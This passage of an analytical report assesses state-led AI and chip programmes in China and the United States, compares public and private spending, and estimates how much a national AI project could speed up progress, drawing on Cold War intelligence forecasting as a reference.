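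A rival's latest success may be the most useful clue that a forecast is too high. Overestimates followed Sputnik and Japan's success in cars and computer chips. Soon after the 1949 test, the US Air Force exaggerated how quickly the Soviets could attack with atomic weapons. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. The 1953 test is an exception if the forecast before it counts as an underestimate. The cases are few, and most concern one country, but they suggest that forecasters should be wary of raising every estimate after a rival's success.

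### The forecasts nobody remembers

Inquiries and historians usually focus on dramatic errors rather than accurate forecasts. The September 1961 estimate, which correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers, is much less famous than the belief in a missile gap that it ended. It also confirmed an earlier figure of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe and had caused much less alarm in the United States.

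Another accurate forecast came from the office that missed the Soviet bomb. In the late 1940s its analysts repeatedly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, even when individual Soviet moves looked threatening. Steury reports that later research has proved them right. The office still lost its reputation because it had failed to anticipate the bomb and the Korean War, and the CIA dissolved it in 1950.

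The errors in the table therefore show how large forecasting mistakes can be, but not how often agencies make them. Estimating the frequency would require a complete list of dated forecasts, including those for programmes that failed quietly or arrived on time.

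## State-led AI and chip programmes so far

Analysts of Chinese and American AI can read most of the official plans, whereas Cold War analysts had to find a state project that was hidden from them. But private companies do most of the work with their own money, so it is hard to tell what the state adds. The programmes are also unfinished, and many of the sums in the headlines are pledges.

### China's plans and funds

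China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025 and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the value of the "core" AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), an industry ministry official put the 2025 value above 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $180 billion. By that figure, the industry passed the 2030 target five years early. But officials decide what counts as core, and an industry's value is weak evidence of how good its best models are.

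Chinese Communist Party leaders set the direction, which Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, traces through two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Ministries and local governments then turn that direction into programmes. Beijing's city government and central ministries backed a new institute for AGI in 2020, and Anhui province offered contest winners subsidies that could reach millions of dollars. The state also builds computing centres and sets standards, and officials expect firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products.

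Johnson disputes the common view that Beijing cares mainly about applying AI. He notes that the 2017 plan already listed general AI models among its research goals, and that the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The documents he cites are good evidence that officials want AGI but much weaker evidence of a crash programme, because they contain no overall budget for one and the AI Plus target for 2027 measures how widely people use AI.

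The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in the same direction. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the state planning commission will organise AI Plus projects, giving priority to mining, work at height and disaster response, and China already has more than 30 national pilot bases where firms can test AI applications.

The commission also claims that AI has reached more than 80% of China's key industries. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* gives the industry ministry's figure, which is that just over 30% of large manufacturers use AI. Both could be true if the commission counts an industry once some of its firms have adopted AI. A forecaster would need to know how officials define adoption before treating a target as met.

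China has two main kinds of national fund, one for AI and one for chips. The AI fund has 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion, and Caixin reports that it has invested in a first group of projects. The ministry also wants it to draw in private capital. The government has set up three much larger chip funds, with 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $100 billion altogether. These figures are registered capital, the amount that the finance ministry, state banks and other shareholders promise to pay in over several years. They therefore overstate what the funds had spent at any given date, but they exclude the tax breaks, cheap loans and local subsidies that chipmakers also receive.

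### The American programmes

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. It suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. The commission attached no budget and had no power to create the programme. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

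The closest programme to that proposal is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Journalists and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Genesis gives scientists AI, supercomputers and quantum computers to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biology, but it does not aim to build the most capable AI model.

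Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, runs the Genesis Mission. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), he says the goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity of the $1 trillion that Americans spend on research each year, which requires productivity growth of about 7% a year. With a research elasticity (λ) of 0.5, doubling research output through spending alone would require quadrupling the budget, adding $3 trillion a year. Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single result, which will make the goal hard to check in 2035.

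Funding for the Genesis Mission has been modest so far. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Both chambers rejected the request, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work. In early December 2026 Congress had not passed a budget, so the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

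The Genesis Mission's awards are smaller again. The mission supported 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The latest second-phase awards total $159 million for 12 projects, or about $13 million each (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

Congress has not passed new funding, so some of the agencies' $5 billion probably comes from their existing research budgets. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. If the reports are right, Genesis partly redirects existing research funding, and any gains have to be weighed against the work that lost support.

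The White House's steps on AI since September 2026 concern oversight. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed a voluntary safety accord. On 4 October, he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the force has 120 days (until 1 February 2027) to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and that Clayton is considering compulsory incident reports.

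Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed, including hiring outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and adopting minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the listed deadlines concerns funding for AI development. The Justice Department's new task force, described in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is meant to protect American AI from foreign agents and criminals.

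The companies still decide what to train and when, and they keep the finished models, so none of this would count as government-led development under the strict test that the workshop on the US government's role used. If the controls affect the pace of AI at all, they are more likely to slow it than to speed it up. The United States has put far more public money into chips, through the CHIPS Act's $39 billion of manufacturing subsidies. In August 2025 the government converted part of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10%.

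### Public and private money

| Item | Sum | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, 2026 | About $725 billion | Company plans |
| All Chinese AI investment, 2026 | $139 billion | Forecast |
| China's three national chip funds, since 2014 | About $100 billion | Promised over many years |
| China's national AI fund | About $9 billion | First investments made |
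| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Committed |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | Promised, mostly in kind |
| Genesis Mission, Energy Department, fiscal 2027 | About $468 million | Senate draft |
| Genesis Mission, latest second-phase awards | $159 million | Awarded |

The four American companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, so in two and a half days they would spend as much as the agencies have committed to Genesis. Even the companies' gifts to Genesis are worth about half of what the government has committed.

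The Chinese total comes from *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), an article on the small news site Radar Digital. The article reports investment growth of 103% in 2026 and sales of AI models of only $10.7 billion. It also reports that an official Party publication has warned against building data centres without enough demand. The total includes both public and private money, so the gap between China and the United States does not show how much their state efforts differ.

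A rough calculation suggests the direct sums could add little to the pace of progress. Suppose the four companies spend a fifth of their $725 billion on work that improves models, and the government adds the whole $5 billion to that work in one year. Effort rises by about 3.4%. With λ at 0.5, the pace rises by 1.7%, so a year's progress arrives about six days sooner. If China added its whole $9 billion AI fund to the other $130 billion of investment in one year, the same method would give about 12 days. Both figures are overestimates, because Genesis money goes to other sciences and the Chinese fund will spend its capital over several years.

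Spending is a poor measure of some kinds of state influence. Governments train engineers in public universities, approve power stations, and control which chips can be imported or exported, any of which could matter more than a state investment fund. But these policies mostly help or hinder every firm in a country, so they don't amount to choosing one technology, and no one has a good estimate of how much AI progress depends on them. If we judge by who pays for the leading models and decides to build them, the state directs only a small part of AI progress in the United States. It directs more in China, though probably less than the official plans suggest.

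### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, so it did not advance the frontier of ability. People were surprised that a Chinese company had made it, apparently for very little money. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, it shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Investors reacted even more strongly, and Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

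The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* repeats the claim that DeepSeek's R1 cost $5.6 million to train on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only V3's final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek published the calculation in December 2024, almost four weeks before it released R1, so people who read technical papers had a warning that stock market investors missed.

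High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funded DeepSeek. It had stocked up on Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls stopped the sales. There is no public sign that a ministry chose the company or gave it much money before it released its R1 model. In 2017, six years before DeepSeek was founded, the government picked a "national team" of AI companies led by Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek.

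Two essays nevertheless treat R1 as a product of Chinese strategy. One, written for the World Economic Forum by a former Baidu employee, credits the 2017 plan, state venture funds, technical education and close ties between universities and firms. He thinks anyone who had looked at these would have seen the breakthrough coming. But the same conditions existed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and no Chinese company had an equivalent. They may help explain why China could catch up, but not when it would. His examples of state-backed start-ups are Zhipu and Baichuan, which came out of universities, whereas his account of DeepSeek is mostly about engineers coping with a chip shortage.

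DeepSeek, the company that made R1, seems to have influenced the Chinese state's AI plan at least as much as the reverse. Xi Jinping held the Politburo's second session on AI three months after R1 appeared, and Johnson says the model helped persuade the leadership that AGI was within reach. This evidence counts against his view that R1 belongs to a single state-directed project that joins frontier research to wide use.

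The American government may have shaped the design of DeepSeek's R1 more directly than the Chinese government did. Nvidia made the H800, a slower version of its best chip, to comply with American export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around its limits. According to the World Economic Forum essay, the controls gave Chinese firms a reason to do more with fewer resources.

R1 is therefore better evidence about a well-funded private laboratory than about state investment. DeepSeek's next model is better evidence about state direction. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train it on Huawei's chips, but that the training runs kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, delaying the launch. If that account is right, official support for home-grown chips slowed progress towards another national goal,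 advanced AI.

### Chips, from first sample to volume

The Chinese state plays a larger part in chips, particularly in *lithography*, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to pay for a domestic machine while they could buy better ones from ASML, a Dutch company. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the pattern.

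In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The "7-nanometre" label refers to a generation of chips, not a physical length. The United States had tried to hold Chinese firms at roughly the 14-nanometre generation with rules issued in October 2022, so the phone embarrassed officials in Washington. It surprised specialists less, because TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a simpler 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in 2022.

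SMIC had used imported DUV machines and exposed the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can add faults, which lower the *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield on its most advanced chips was less than a third of that of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more. If a third as many chips on a wafer work, the wafer cost per working chip triples, so SMIC or its customers must have been absorbing part of the loss.

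SMIC could make such chips earlier than the rules intended, but it did not close the gap. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei's best phone chip of late 2025 performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone.

News about Chinese lithography shows a similar gap between making a first product and making a useful quantity. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese firms to make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in about the mid-2030s. In July The Information, an American news site, relied on two unnamed sources to report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing them, with the first due at three Chinese chipmakers that year. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), from ChinaTechNews,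 treats the news as a rebuke to the forecasters. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) more cautiously describes it as a move towards limited commercial use.

The forecast may still prove right. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese firm would reach ASML's present volume in 2031 if its output doubled every year, or in 2034 if it grew by half. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the Chinese machines work less well than ASML's.

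China is further from making chips with its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with the help of former ASML engineers, had built a prototype in early 2025 that produced EUV light but no working chips. According to Reuters, the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The prototype surprised outsiders, partly because the government had kept the project secret.

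Huawei's consumer chief has since confirmed the effort to develop an EUV lithography machine but gave no date, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Chinese start-up, Landau Flint, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. In *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), iXBT gives the power of one of the company's sources as just over 15 watts, but commercial machines need hundreds. A machine with a 500-watt source can expose roughly 200 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would allow about six if light were the only limit.

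| Forecast of Chinese EUV | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the prototype | Government goal, according to Reuters | 2028 |
| Working chips from the prototype | People close to the project, according to Reuters | 2030 |
| Light source ready for series production | Landau Flint staff | 2029 to 2031 |
| China's own EUV machines | The Swiss bank UBS | About 2036 |
| Chips for sale, at ASML's historical pace | Extrapolation | 2043 |

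The UBS forecast comes from CNews' *Инвесторы* (2026), which also reports the bank's view that China's lithography had reached ASML's 2004 level. The last row assumes that China will take as long as ASML did to get from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to chips on sale, in 2019. The CIA made a similar assumption when it used the American bomb project as a timetable for the Soviet one. Chinese engineers know that EUV lithography works, and some of them helped to build it, so the row's date of 2043 is probably too late. But a chipmaker needs machines that run day and night at a good yield, whereas a few bombs were enough for the Soviet Union. The rows also measure different things, so the government could meet its 2028 goal with a handful of chips without proving UBS wrong.

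### How far behind

Researchers can measure the gap between models more exactly than the gap between chip factories, but the usual figures are easy to misread because many concern *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025 Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

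Part of the difference is that some leading open-weight models of those years came from American companies, such as Meta. Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed. The open-weight lag therefore compares open models with closed ones, and it can shrink when an American company publishes a model, even if China's capabilities haven't changed.

Comparing release dates can also misstate the lag between American and Chinese models. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and starts selling access in July, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equal one in June and publishes it in August. The lag between releases is one month, but the lag in capability is five. American companies that hold back models for safety reasons will seem less far ahead than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on American models' answers. To the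 extent that this happened, a short lag reflects how fast a follower can copy, and the follower might slow down if the leader stopped offering its best models to the public.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones also depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and a gap on those tasks may not hold for mathematics or writing. The same gap can also equal a different number of months in different skills. If a Chinese model can handle tasks half as long as the best American model can, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the Chinese model is four months behind. In a skill where doubling takes a year, it is a year behind.

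None of these gaps measures the effect of state investment, because a seven-month lag could mean that Chinese subsidies achieved little or that China would have been two years behind without them.

### Causes that arrived together

The effect of state funding on Chinese chipmaking is hard to isolate because the third national chip fund, tighter American export controls and heavy demand for AI chips all came within a few years of one another, and each gave Chinese firms a reason to improve. For example, CNews reports that China's share of ASML's revenue from new machines fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, and attributes the fall to China's drive for self-sufficiency. Export limits or higher sales elsewhere would also lower the share.

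Observers can still learn some things before the programmes end. A single working sample can refute a claim that a country cannot make something, as the 2023 phone chip did. Forecasts that give a date, such as those for EUV, can be checked when that date arrives, whatever caused the outcome. Comparisons within China may eventually help to show the state's contribution too, for instance if start-ups backed by the national AI fund grow faster than similar ones it turned down. As with the state venture funds, though, faster growth would not prove good judgement, and here the sample will be small.

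Early evidence is also skewed towards successes, because companies show working prototypes at trade fairs, while idle data centres and cancelled projects may take years to come to light. A forecaster who judged Chinese programmes by the news of 2026 would therefore probably overrate them, except where the government has kept the work secret, as it did with the Shenzhen prototype. If Chinese factories are making chips on their own EUV machines by 2031, UBS will have been about five years too pessimistic. Even then, it will be hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the ministries that funded the machines and how much to the American controls that left Chinese chipmakers no alternative.

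## Forecasting AI progress under a national programme

The state AI programmes of 2026 are too small beside private spending to show what a much larger one could do, so forecasters have to calculate it. In July 2025, Berg and Ho did so for an American project that would take over the computing power of private AI companies and spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of Apollo. They concluded that the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around two years ahead of the existing trend. The training run would use about 500 times the compute of the largest model known at the time and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

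### From dollars to FLOP

Berg and Ho started with $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of American GDP, and assumed that 80% of it would pay for chips. In 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought about 22 billion calculations a second. They expected newer chips to improve on that by 30% a year.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three years of chip purchases | $586 billion |
| Computing power bought | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second, or about 17 million H100s |
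| 100 days at full speed | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The same at 40% of full speed, to allow for time spent waiting for data | 0.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The same with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

They compared this with Nvidia's sales. If American purchases of AI hardware kept growing on trend, they would average about $230 billion a year and total 27 million *H100-equivalents* (computing power expressed as a number of H100s). Berg and Ho calculated that this hardware could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the 40% speed and 8-bit numbers from the table gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, very close to their headline figure.

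Private companies were therefore already on course to buy about as many chips as the project would. Berg and Ho think that putting all the chips under one organisation accounts for about one year of the project's two-year advantage. The other year has to come from building faster and giving a single training run a larger share of the chips, which leaves fewer for research experiments. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the leading company to use at most about a fifth of its computing power for training runs in 2027 and 35% for experiments. A project that gave every chip to one run for 100 days would have to stop its experiments during that time.

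Electricity could also limit the project. Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho thought a determined government could supply the power. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

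The 7.4-gigawatt figure is probably too low. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the chips' power use by the same 40% factor as their speed, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Dean expected data centres to need 550 to 750 watts per H100-equivalent between 2025 and 2027, which comes to 15 to 20 gigawatts for the same chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that all American AI data centres together will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and the largest planned site 3.3 gigawatts. The project would therefore have had to split its run between several distant sites, which adds points of failure.

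Berg and Ho themselves caution that a war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start such a project but would also cut off the supply of chips. They also caution that developers have to test a very large run with a series of smaller ones first, which takes time whatever the budget. Berg and Ho also left out the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices. That effect could be large, because Dean expected limited capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to hold growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year. If suppliers can't make more chips, extra public money mostly raises their price.

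The estimate's timeline is also out of date, because it assumed three years of purchases ending in 2027. If the government instead started buying in 2027 and took over no private chips, cheaper computing means it could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists the largest known run as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that growth continued, private training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029, before a government project with Apollo's budget.

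### How much a state can add to private spending

Public money would have had a much larger effect in 2020. The largest AI projects then cost about $100 million, so a five-year project costing $1 trillion would have been 10,000 times larger. An OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase would have taken just under four years.

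In late 2025, Epoch AI (2025) expected total investment in AI data centres to pass $300 billion by the end of the year. That is about 1% of American GDP, a larger share than Apollo or the Manhattan Project took at their peaks. The four largest technology companies then planned capital spending of $725 billion for 2026. Another $244 billion would raise that total by a third.

A forecaster can convert any such increase into time:

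years gained = log(multiple of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a third more compute equals about two months of growth. This estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, and fivefold growth may not last. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year to the end of 2027, but the world's total stock to grow 2.25-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, compute at one site could grow about 3.2-fold a year.

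| What the state does | Compute multiplied by | Gain at 5x growth | Gain at 3.4x growth | Gain at 2.25x growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $244 billion a year | 1.34 | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Pools the three leading developers | 2.5 | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Pools all American AI compute | 4.5 | 11 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Pools everything and adds $244 billion | 6 | 13 months | 18 months | 27 months |

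The multiple of 4.5 is the midpoint of Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single developer. Dean's projections for the end of 2027 give a similar ratio of about 4.4, with American companies owning about 87% of the world's AI compute and the leading developer using 20%. But to reach that ratio, the project would have to take every AI chip those companies own, including those that run search engines and serve paying customers. If it absorbed only the three leading developers, with 20%, 15% and 15% of the world's compute, it would have 2.5 times as much as the leader.

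These multiples will go out of date. Epoch AI reports that companies other than the top laboratories still use most AI compute, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the total and may become a much larger share of it within a few years. Pooling would then gain less, because the leader would already hold more of the available compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, which a forecaster could use to update the multiples.

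The two-month gain from money alone rests on rough assumptions. Not all of the $725 billion pays for AI, so the extra $244 billion may raise AI spending by more than a third. The calculation also assumes that the project can buy chips at the same price as before and that the largest training run gets a proportional share of the increase. The last assumption favours the programme, since the new money could just as easily buy chips that serve government users.

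Capability also depends on more than compute. A model trained with five times the compute is usually better, but its developers need data, working software and people who can fix what breaks at a new scale. Berg and Ho mention that GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models, took longer to train and required much more human effort than expected. The months in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess for how much sooner a particular ability would arrive.

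### How likely a national project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in 2025 in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated how likely the United States was to run such a project successfully. They made private estimates, saw one another's reasons and the record of 35 past innovations, discussed them, and estimated again. The organisers averaged the answers without asking for a consensus.

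The participants considered a system that lets leading AI research teams do in one week what would take them ten weeks without AI. They assumed such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%.

Participants thought a consortium of several laboratories was the most likely form for a national programme, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and to nationalising a company midway, and 3% to legal compulsion. One participant noted that a consortium might need government coordination but not government money, in which case Congress would not have to approve a huge budget. If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the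 military or the intelligence agencies would control the project.

Discussion changed few minds. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates after seeing how often the government had led past innovations, but their final answers followed their initial ones closely. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a different and vaguer target. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

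Washington could start a programme and still fail the workshop's strict test by losing to a private company, so the 34% is not the chance that it will start one. The participants also expected a short timeline to reduce the state's chances. Four argued that the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had enacted a plan.

That argument has become stronger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report in November 2026 suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. On the other side, officials are paying much more attention to AI than at the time of the workshop. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new body has no statutory authority and that its first task is to recommend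 oversight. A forecaster who expects the tenfold system around 2030 could reasonably go below 34%.

### What a state can hide

Observers can learn of a national programme without an official announcement, because a training run on the scale Berg and Ho describe needs buildings that anyone with satellite pictures can find. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outdoors. Epoch AI measures these chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, far too many to vet thoroughly. For these reasons, Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a poor analogy for AI with respect to secrecy.

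Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might enforce a treaty on AI and how each detection method fails as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same rooftop units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. These findings come from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

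A state can block some of the methods for detecting a hidden AI data centre. Aircraft need permission to fly over the site, and electricity records are useful only if the power company shares them. Satellites need no permission, so they are the main way to monitor a rival. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that the possibility can't be ruled out. They put the upper limit at about a million chips, roughly the number worldwide that researchers cannot trace to an owner.

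Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than training Grok 4 took. Epoch AI expected the largest training run to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years of Grok 4. A hidden site with 100,000 could therefore match the 2025 frontier, but by 2027 would be two years behind in compute.

A data centre's purpose is much easier to hide than its existence. 404 Media, an American technology news outlet, quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because some rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are secret. A government could rent half of a commercial site without any change visible from space. Many data centres below 100 megawatts are also easy to overlook, and together they could hold significant computing power.

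Algorithmic improvements leave no physical trace. A team that found a way to train the same model with a third of the compute would gain the equivalent of eight to eleven months of hardware growth, and satellites would not detect it. Such secrets do leak when researchers change jobs, but a state project could restrict that. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that rival governments can probably see AI projects well at present, because the work needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A forecaster can therefore estimate the size of a rival's project fairly well, but an estimate of its efficiency could be wrong by a year or so in either direction.

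### A worked forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster expects the tenfold research system to arrive in December 2030 if no national project starts. She gives it a 10% chance of arriving before December 2028 and a 10% chance of arriving after December 2035. These dates are invented.

She first estimates a 20% chance that a large American programme starts by January 2028, which is between Metaculus's 13% and the workshop's 34%. She splits this evenly between a programme that only adds money and one that pools the three leading developers. Her estimate is a judgement, and the workshop's wide interval shows how far informed people can differ.

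Next she estimates the added resources. Money alone would multiply compute by 1.34 if chipmakers could meet the demand. Dean's limits on packaging and memory suggest they can't, so she assumes higher prices absorb half the money, which leaves a multiple of 1.17. Pooling multiplies compute by 2.5. She uses growth of 3.4 times a year because she doubts that fivefold growth can last to 2030.

She then uses the table of growth rates to convert resources into time, which gives 1.5 months for the money and nine months for pooling. Because parallel work overlaps, she applies the research production function with λ at 0.5, treating research effort as growing in step with compute. Pooling from January 2028 then brings the date forward by about seven months. The reduction for overlap is fairly small because effort would have grown quickly anyway. The gain is five months with λ at 0.25 and nearly nine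 with λ at 1.

Finally, she accounts for delays that money cannot shorten. New data centres take time to build, so the extra money has little effect in the first year. She guesses that merging three companies will delay progress by three months, because it means moving staff, combining incompatible software and deciding whose model design to keep.

| | No programme | Money only | Pooling three developers |
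|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Compute multiplied by | 1 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| Gain from compute growth alone | 0 | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| Gain with λ at 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 months | 7 months |
| Gain after delays | 0 | 1 month | 4 months |

Weighted by their probabilities, these gains bring the expected date forward by about two weeks, so the mere possibility of a programme should hardly change her forecast. If the government announces that it will pool the developers, she should move her date to August 2030. Other reasonable inputs would give a different answer. Pooling all American AI compute with the same delays would bring the date forward by about eight months, while a merger that lost a year of progress would delay the system by five months compared with no project.

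The programme makes the least difference to the earliest arrival dates, because the companies would be almost finished when it began. If the system would have arrived in December 2028 without a programme, pooling that began in January 2028 would save less than four months, and delays from the merger would cancel nearly all of that gain.

Secrecy widens the forecast more than it shifts its centre. Forecasters normally narrow their estimates as companies release new models, and a closed project would end those releases. The forecaster might move the early end of her range to September 2028, in case the project makes a large hidden gain in efficiency, and the late end to December 2036, in case it ties the best researchers to a failing design. No formula gives these dates, but they follow from the earlier finding that secrecy makes errors larger in both directions. She also needs a separate estimate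 of when the public will find out, which could be many months after the system works.

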